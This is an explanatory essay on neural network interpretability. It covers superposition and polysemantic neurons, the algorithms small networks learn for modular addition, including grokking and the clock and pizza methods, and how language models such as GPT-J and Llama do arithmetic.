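The smallest case has two features and one number, h, to hold them. The network can use h for one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It then recovers x₁ as relu(h) and x₂ as relu(−h). If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, both outputs are correct. But if x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.2, so the outputs are 0.2 and 0, each too low by 0.5.

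Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are present. Suppose the features matter equally and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The average squared error from sharing is then p²/3. If the network stores only x₁ and always outputs the average value of x₂, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7.

| How often each feature is present | Error if they share the number | Error if one feature gets it |
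|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.098 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

When Elhage and colleagues varied how rare and how important the features were, trained networks switched abruptly between these strategies. Sharing would never be worthwhile without the relu, because x₁ would produce a spurious negative value for x₂ even when x₂ was absent.

The interference is a spandrel. It acts like a connection of strength −1 between the two features, although nothing in the data links them. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread call such connections interference weights. The sharing itself isn't a kludge, because no simpler way of holding both features in a single number works as well.

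It is much less certain that real networks do this with their neurons. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. In their basic experiments the features were unrelated by design, so a network short of space couldn't merge several kinds of car into a general "car" feature. The shorter list h also has no relu of its own, which makes it more like a transformer's running sum than a layer of neurons.

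Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running sum but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the sum needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which the network probably couldn't correct efficiently enough to be worthwhile. Linsefors adds that a method for splitting a network's weights into components finds fewer active components than neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were heavily superposed.

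Some older evidence favours superposition in part of the network. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In early layers, small combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single, more abstract feature.

### Sharing by accident

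Two features can also end up in the same neuron when the network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Random starting weights can leave several features closest to the same neuron, and noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

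Having many spare neurons wouldn't prevent such accidents. If 1,000 features were each assigned to one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs would share a neuron. Training may also put little pressure on these features to separate. In the two-feature example, sharing a neuron causes an average error of only 0.00003 when each feature is present 1% of the time.

This kind of polysemanticity is a spandrel, since the pairing of features came from the starting weights and training never favoured it. It is also closer to a kludge than superposition is, because a simpler arrangement would fit in the same network, and the network lacks it because of its history. The amount of needless complication depends on how much extra machinery later layers need to tell the two features apart.

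Finding that a neuron responds to two things doesn't show why it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that researchers can prove a layer holds more features than neurons only by recovering that many features from it, and labeling the neurons doesn't do this. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes, including features that lie in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as a and b did in the example with two tilted axes.

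Sometimes a neuron that seems to have two jobs has only one. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), measures of superposition can count a word with several senses as several concepts. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might only be detecting the word.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake detecting "iy" and detecting "do it yourself" for unrelated jobs.

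Recursive generalization is the explanation for polysemantic neurons that most resembles evolution. If it is right, a neuron's odd combination of jobs reflects how the neuron developed, much as the position of the lungs reflects their origin as pouches in the gullet. Under superposition, the network could have paired its features in many almost equally good ways, so we can learn very little from the pairs it ended up with.

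The best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied these mixtures. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features meant to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. So a shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer so hard to interpret.

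Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a lack of space, the small networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

The essay also reinterprets a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata, who helped to find the circuit, had thought that later neurons recovered the car signal, but the essay reports that none of them do. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This contradicts the analysis in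 *Zoom In*, which ruled out a subtle shared feature. Pictures of V shapes without cats or cars would be a good test.

For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative outputs, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's assessment |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
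| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Earlier results were far worse. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small model on a 14-point scale for how interpretable they were, and the median neuron scored 0.

Better tools explain some of the difference. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The result also depends on judgements about what counts as the same job, such as whether to include the other voyages and steam engines on which the Titanic neuron fires weakly. Cammarata says the percentages depend on such choices and warns against treating them as precise.

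### Testing strong firings

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these ideas more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that rise would reduce the typical probability the model assigns to the actual next token by about 6%. This average could still hide serious damage on rare kinds of text.

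They also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its firings into modes by the computation it was part of. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, so the rare mode could be an offshoot of the kind Cammarata describes, though the shared ending alone doesn't establish that.

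AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a separate model could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Neither result rules out that a neuron has a second job, because a description of its main job might be enough to produce both.

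The researchers also ablated neurons and replaced their activity with values that a model predicted from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo, a better sign that the descriptions capture what the neurons contribute. The result applies only to strong firings, however, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the running sum. A neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture because it fires on very different texts may add the same thing each time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

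Their finding that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer is therefore about outputs. They read those outputs with the J-lens, a technique for identifying concepts a model is ready to put into words, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues argue that models also do a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath those concepts. The J-lens might miss a neuron's second contribution if it went only into that processing.

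Other researchers have found neurons useful without claiming that each has a single job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Neurons described the activity just as sparsely. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. When a model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons handled particular steps, and changing their activity changed the answer.

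Concepts can still depend on combinations of neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that related concepts, such as the days of the week, share a core set of neurons, and that each concept also has its own neurons that distinguish it from the others. A neuron in the shared core may therefore be perfectly interpretable without indicating which day the model is representing. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that how much such combinations matter is still an open question.

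### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

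| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, inneratom-ai found that the share kept under their rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% if one also counts the neurons in an always-on expert. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

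These numbers suggest that it would be hard to follow everything a large model does with a single token, but they don't show that the neurons are arbitrary mixtures. A larger model may use more knowledge on each token, and 286,000 neurons could each have one clear job. The 2.9% limit is also usually stricter for larger models, because they start from a lower loss.

inneratom-ai's result on routing is a more direct challenge. Expert neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but this holds only for the tokens that the router sends to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron may therefore seem clean because it receives a narrow range of inputs. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used,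 where routing depends much less on what the token is. Nor can routing account for Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, since that model is dense.

### Unusual text and weak signals

The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes trying the methods on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A neuron with one job in ordinary prose could have another on text like this, where unexpected behaviour is most worrying. The post also sensibly suggests that explanations should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

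*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports widespread polysemanticity, but one of its main examples is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers identified the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to positive film reviews and the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones. More than 60% of the neurons in each group were also in the other, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But positive and negative reviews share most of their subject matter, so a neuron that responds to talk about films would appear in both groups.

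*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also reports, more convincingly, that different concepts tended to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap between their ranges. If this is common, studying only a neuron's strongest activations will miss the concepts that activate it more weakly.

Cammarata's 90% also needs to be compared with the result for neurons from an untrained model, rated in the same way, which would show how much of the figure comes from the raters' ability to find a theme. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

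Experts who responded in October were mostly cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. The November experiments weaken Potts's complaint. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His objection holds even if most neurons are readable, because labeling every neuron wouldn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

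### Readable parts of a kludged circuit

A circuit can be a kludge even when each of its neurons is easy to interpret. In the patched network for |x|, both neurons on the positive side fire in proportion to x when x is positive. Neither is polysemantic, but the circuit still overshoots and corrects itself for no good reason. Similarly, the recurrent laryngeal nerve takes a detour through the chest, even though anatomists can describe everything it does.

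A polysemantic neuron also doesn't have to be part of a kludge, since sharing may be the best solution when neurons are scarce. Readable neurons are evidence against one kind of entanglement, in which unrelated jobs share a neuron, but they provide little evidence about redundancy, patches or leftovers.

Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show why the difference matters. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Several readable paths led to the same answer. The paths could be backups or separate pieces of evidence that add up. A model's answer depends on which word scores highest, so it can stay the same even when several contributions are lost. The ablation test for redundancy would help distinguish these two possibilities if researchers measured the scores as well as the final answer.

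Recursive generalization could also produce kludges from readable parts. If a neuron's new use requires a different output from its old one, other neurons have to cancel or redirect what it adds. Tigges and colleagues traced two circuits that distinguish the different meanings of a neuron's firing. This extra machinery is needless only if giving each meaning its own neuron would be simpler overall. For "John", both uses need the same output, so sharing a neuron is efficient.

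To decide such cases, researchers need to know which parts belong to the circuit, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that they still lack a clear account of what a circuit is. But patches may be easier to find than whole circuits. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers could therefore search for later neurons that add the opposite of what earlier ones added, then run the ablation test for patches on each pair.

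## When a small network is fully reverse-engineered, is its algorithm clean?

The best-understood trained networks do modular addition, and the main algorithm researchers have found in them is clean. Modular addition is how we add hours on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12, which is called the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and then worked out how it did so.

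The task has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

### Adding with angles

The finished network turns each number into an angle. A frequency k places the number t on a circle at an angle of wt, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Its attention heads and neurons then add the angles of the two inputs, a and b, using identities from school trigonometry:

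cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network needs no extra step to handle sums past 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

The network does this at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. Each frequency on its own gives the right answer the top score, but the lead can be tiny, so the other four are not redundant. In the 100 + 20 example, the right answer is 7. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 is 8 × 14 = 112 places from 7, one short of a full turn, so the two are neighbours on the circle. The table weights the frequencies equally, roughly as the network does.

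| Frequency | Angle between 7 and 15 | Score for 7 | Score for 15 | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.2° | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 35 | 172.0° | 1 | −0.990 | 1.990 |
| 41 | 35.0° | 1 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| 42 | 9.6° | 1 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 52 | 114.7° | 1 | −0.418 | 1.418 |
| All five | | 5 | 1.395 | 3.605 |

Each frequency alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong answer, but which wrong answer depends on the frequency. With all five frequencies combined, the highest-scoring wrong answer is the one that is off by 16, and the right answer scores 2.4 higher. Frequency 14 alone, made five times as strong, would give the right answer a lead of only 0.008.

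Using more frequencies would work even better. Modulus 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and if the network spread the same total weight evenly over all of them, the right answer would lead every wrong one by about 5. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that, for a fixed number of neurons, using all the frequencies separates right answers from wrong ones the most.

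Ablation confirms that each of the five frequencies contributes to the network's performance. Removing any one of them from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Most of the neurons are clean too. Of the 512, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Some details are less tidy. Two of the four attention heads have nearly opposite attention patterns but otherwise nearly identical effects, so their variations cancel and the pair just strengthens the five frequencies. Constant attention in both heads would have the same combined effect, which makes the opposing patterns look like a small kludge. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network needs this boost because weight decay keeps its stored cosines and sines small, but that doesn't explain why the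 patterns vary. The network also stores a sixth frequency that its later parts barely use. It could be a leftover, or it may never have been useful.

### Clearing out the memorised answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for early signs of it in copies of the network saved during training. In one test, they kept only the five frequencies in the output to see how well the algorithm worked without interference. In another, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs to see how much the network still relied on memorization.

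| Phase | Passes through the training pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network learned the training pairs without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The algorithm gradually took over on the training pairs, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised solution shrank and the loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly |

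The algorithm was therefore largely in place before the jump. By then the memorised solution was becoming redundant, so weight decay could gradually shrink it without making the training answers worse, as it could with the patch in the network for |x|. In the run without weight decay, the network never grokked and the algorithm didn't seem to form.

Weight decay favours efficient circuits, which aren't always clean, so it can remove a clean algorithm as well as a memorised solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to the general circuit being more efficient than the memorising one, meaning that it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. The weights the general circuit needs stay the same size however many pairs it has to handle, while memorising needs larger weights with each added pair. With few enough pairs, memorising should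 be more efficient, so a network that has grokked should lose the algorithm if it continues training on a much smaller set. This happened on many tasks, and accuracy on unseen pairs often fell to nearly zero.

Gradient descent may sometimes replace one general circuit with a better one. Some networks in the same work reached middling accuracy on unseen pairs and only later solved the task fully, possibly because they first found an inefficient general circuit and then a more efficient one. If so, training replaced an inferior design, which evolution never did with the giraffe's laryngeal nerve.

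He and colleagues also found a clean-up, but of a different kind of memorised solution. They trained a network on 75% of the pairs for modulus 23, with strong weight decay. While the network was memorising, the frequencies it would eventually use were already growing, but each neuron mixed several of them. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. In that network, memorisation and the algorithm shared the same neurons from the start, so the clean-up was more like refining a rough version of the algorithm than removing a separate mechanism.

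These methods can miss other parts of the history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. A measure built around the five surviving frequencies can't identify a different general solution that formed and disappeared during training.

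### Why different runs choose different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four learned the same kind of algorithm, but with different frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, for example, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation*, by Ding, Guo and colleagues, reports that the frequencies compete during training. A new network contains faint traces of every frequency, but only a few survive. The most likely to survive are those that are strong in the random starting weights or grow fastest in the first steps. More survive when the network has more room to store each number. Ding and colleagues compare this to species competing for resources, and linear equations inspired by those of ecology describe the process well.

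The outcome depends on history, but that doesn't make it a kludge. When the modulus is prime, such as 113, renumbering the points turns any frequency into any other, so no frequency is simpler or better on its own. Only the combination matters, and a random combination usually works. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed to put the right answer well ahead of every wrong one grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the paper's formula gives four random frequencies at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one.

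He et al. prove how frequencies can compete inside a single neuron. In a simplified version of their network, with small random starting weights, the frequencies in a neuron at first grow independently. Each grows faster as it gets stronger, so the neuron comes to be dominated by the frequency that starts strongest and whose input and output waves start closest to the right alignment.

In their main network, different neurons learned different frequencies, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible for modulus 23. Nanda's network used only 5 of 56 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that single-layer networks learn all the frequencies when they receive each number directly, but learn far fewer if they have another layer or learn how to represent the numbers.

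Using many neurons for one frequency isn't wasteful either. Each neuron's output contains the correct cosine plus two unwanted waves, whose positions depend on the neuron's phase (where its own wave starts). When many neurons have evenly spread phases, the unwanted waves largely cancel. Each neuron contributes part of the right answer, so none is there just to correct another, even though the cancellation resembles patching.

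The cancellation leaves two wrong answers with higher scores than the rest. If the network adds 3 and 10 with modulus 23, He and colleagues' formula for an ideal set of neurons gives the right answer, 13, a score of 10.5 in arbitrary units. Most wrong answers get −1, but 6 and 20, the doubles of the two inputs, each get 4.75. These higher scores are spandrels, or by-products, and they do no harm as long as the right answer's lead is large enough.

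### The clock and the pizza

Networks may also learn methods other than the trigonometric one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda's team had found. When they set the attention to always weight both inputs equally, the network seemed to use a different method, which they called the "pizza".

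The pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the slice the midpoint falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock method requires multiplication.

The pizza algorithm relies on the midpoint between two numbers on a circle, so it has trouble when the numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three main circles, which are weak on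 different pairs, it answered more than 90% correctly.

That network also had three companion circles, arranged so that numbers nearly opposite on a main circle were close together on its companion. They look like patches for the blind spots. On their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy, and the finished network made little use of them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early in training to cover the blind spots, and that weight decay later pruned them until they were still visible but hardly used. If so, they are patches that became leftovers, or nearly did. Testing this would require saved copies of the network from earlier in training, where removing the companions should do much more damage than in the finished network.

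In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different. They downloaded Zhong's trained networks and examined all the neurons for one frequency together, just before the relu. In the supposed clock network, as in the pizza network, more than 99% of the variation in those neurons' values lay in two dimensions, and the values formed the disc that the pizza method predicts. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and conclude that the pure clock doesn't occur naturally.

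They also found that networks keep both angles and respond about equally to all pairs when they receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first. This suggests that the blind spot comes from the architecture. A network that has to combine its inputs early may therefore need the extra circles to compensate.

Some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained fall outside this disagreement. Only 34% of their one-layer networks stored the numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did about 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Others stored them along lines or more complicated curves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' proof assumes that each neuron responds to a simple wave in each input, so it can't show that all these networks use the same algorithm.

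### Disagreements about shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about a broader family of tasks, which involve mathematical groups. A group is a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The ways to shuffle five cards form a group, since one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as a single shuffle, and any shuffle can be reversed. Modular addition is a simpler group, in which order doesn't matter.

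Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent the members of a group as matrices, which are tables of numbers, and combine them by multiplication. They reported that networks learn this algorithm consistently, although which matrices they learn, and in what order, varies arbitrarily from run to run. But according to McCracken and colleagues, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reported that networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions used a different algorithm, which sorts shuffles into equal blocks called cosets. One such block is all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. A network can narrow the answer down to one shuffle by identifying which blocks contain it.

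*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tried to unify the explanations and check them with proofs. McCracken and colleagues propose another unification, in which neurons for modular addition pick out approximate blocks of numbers that are close together on a circle. They model this on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the frequencies identify the right one.

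Researchers have reached conflicting descriptions even of tiny networks with every weight available. A unifying description can show that the apparent differences don't matter, but not that a particular network is clean. McCracken and colleagues point out that one abstract algorithm can have many implementations, and an implementation can still contain needless parts, such as the opposing attention patterns in Nanda's network.

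### What the 2026 proofs establish

A second proof by some of the same researchers suggests that the order in single neurons is not specific to modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to every finite group. Mathematicians can break down any function on a group into basic components called irreducible representations, which play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. The proof shows that, although messier resting points exist, each neuron trained from random starting weights settles on a single component with probability 1 (together with its mirror image, where the two differ).

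The proof applies to an idealised two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs and which is trained in continuous time on every possible pair. It also treats learning which components to use separately from increasing their strength.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why training would arrange the answers in a circle rather than as far apart as possible. With modulus 97, maximum separation takes 96 dimensions, while a circle takes two. The extra separation improves the loss by a limited amount, but the circle reduces the weight decay penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. The circle is therefore better overall once weight decay is strong enough. They also argue that the output layer becomes organised first and then pulls the stored numbers into the same plane, while weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. However,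 this theory assumes a single circle, and Nanda's network used five, which take up ten dimensions.

### Why larger networks may be messier

Modular addition has one exact rule, so a network that has learned the rule no longer needs memorised answers. Most of what a language model learns has no such rule. Each country's capital has to be memorised separately, and rules for spelling and grammar have exceptions. A language model therefore has to keep a lot of memorised material alongside whatever general algorithms it learns, and weight decay can't remove all of it.

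The training data also differ from those of language models. The proofs about groups assume that the network sees every possible pair, and Nanda's network saw 30% of them thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step, it learned without grokking because it almost never saw the same pair twice. With only 700 training examples, it grokked. Language models usually see most of their training text only a few times, so they may have no close counterpart to a clean-up that follows heavy repetition.

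Even on modular addition, the algorithm's tidiness depends on how training discourages complexity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, the networks still learned to add, but they typically used more frequencies, up to nine, and no longer stored the numbers as a few clean waves. The networks may have needed more training, or the extra frequencies may have been useful redundancy, since a network trained with dropout has to work with some of its neurons missing.

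## Do language models use general algorithms or piles of special rules?

Language models seem to do arithmetic in both ways, with many specialised neurons together carrying out a fairly general method. Two findings seemed at first to conflict. In 2024 one team reported that language models do arithmetic with a pile of rough rules. In early 2025 another reported that they add by rotating numbers around circles, much as small networks do modular addition. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

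### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave four language models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they ran it on one problem but replaced a single part's activity with that part's activity from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this moved the model towards the second problem's answer, they counted that part as important.

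When Llama3-8B solves an arithmetic problem, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and neurons in the second half of the model's layers then produce the answer. This circuit accounts for about 96% of the model's performance on these problems. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers, or roughly 1.5%, are enough to produce the answer.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem, for example when it is even, and often pass information to later layers. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. For 226 − 68, several rules each add a little to the score for 158, and together they give it the highest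 score.

Ablating all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from about 95% to 66% on average. Ablating neurons from several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

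They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The earliest copy with good arithmetic, from step 23,000, already relied mainly on the rules, and the final set of rules built up gradually until training ended at step 143,000. The neurons that lasted to the end supplied on average 79% of the rules' contribution in the earlier copies. The researchers found no sudden switch like grokking and no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier algorithm.

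The name makes the model's method sound messier than the evidence shows. The researchers defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that people recognise, so a neuron that is part of a general method could still match one of them. Llama3-8B also receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard for the model to add digit by digit, as children learn to.

### Numbers on a helix

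Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could describe a model's activity for a number with nine values: the number itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on four circles, where a full turn takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

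Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the networks that learned modular addition. The table does this for 36 + 59.

| Steps per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, minus full turns | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

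The straight-line part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195. The circles with shorter periods help distinguish numbers that are close together, since 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with the longest period but on opposite sides of the one with the shortest.

Experiments showed that the models use this structure. In GPT-J, transplanting all of the activity for the right number into a run on a different problem raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Transplanting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for transplanting only the nine directions in which the activity varied most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

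The helix works less well outside addition and subtraction. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine general directions raised it by 6.65, so the model must use some information about numbers that the helix leaves out. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' view that circular features are only part of how models do arithmetic.

The two accounts of addition may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds only to the two-step circle fires for every even number, so it looks like a rule for even numbers. One that responds to a short stretch of the 100-step circle looks like a rule for a range of numbers.

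### One adder for months, hours and numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Llama-3.1-8B, connects the circles to individual neurons. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer that are especially important for addition. They fall into separate groups, each handling a circle of a different length. Ablating all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

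Two of the 28 distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gives more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, as expected from the table.

The model also uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays and hours. Asked "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and in later layers turns 14 into February. When the researchers transplanted this intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Sometimes it output 114, which would make sense if the transplanted circles determine the last two digits but not the hundreds.

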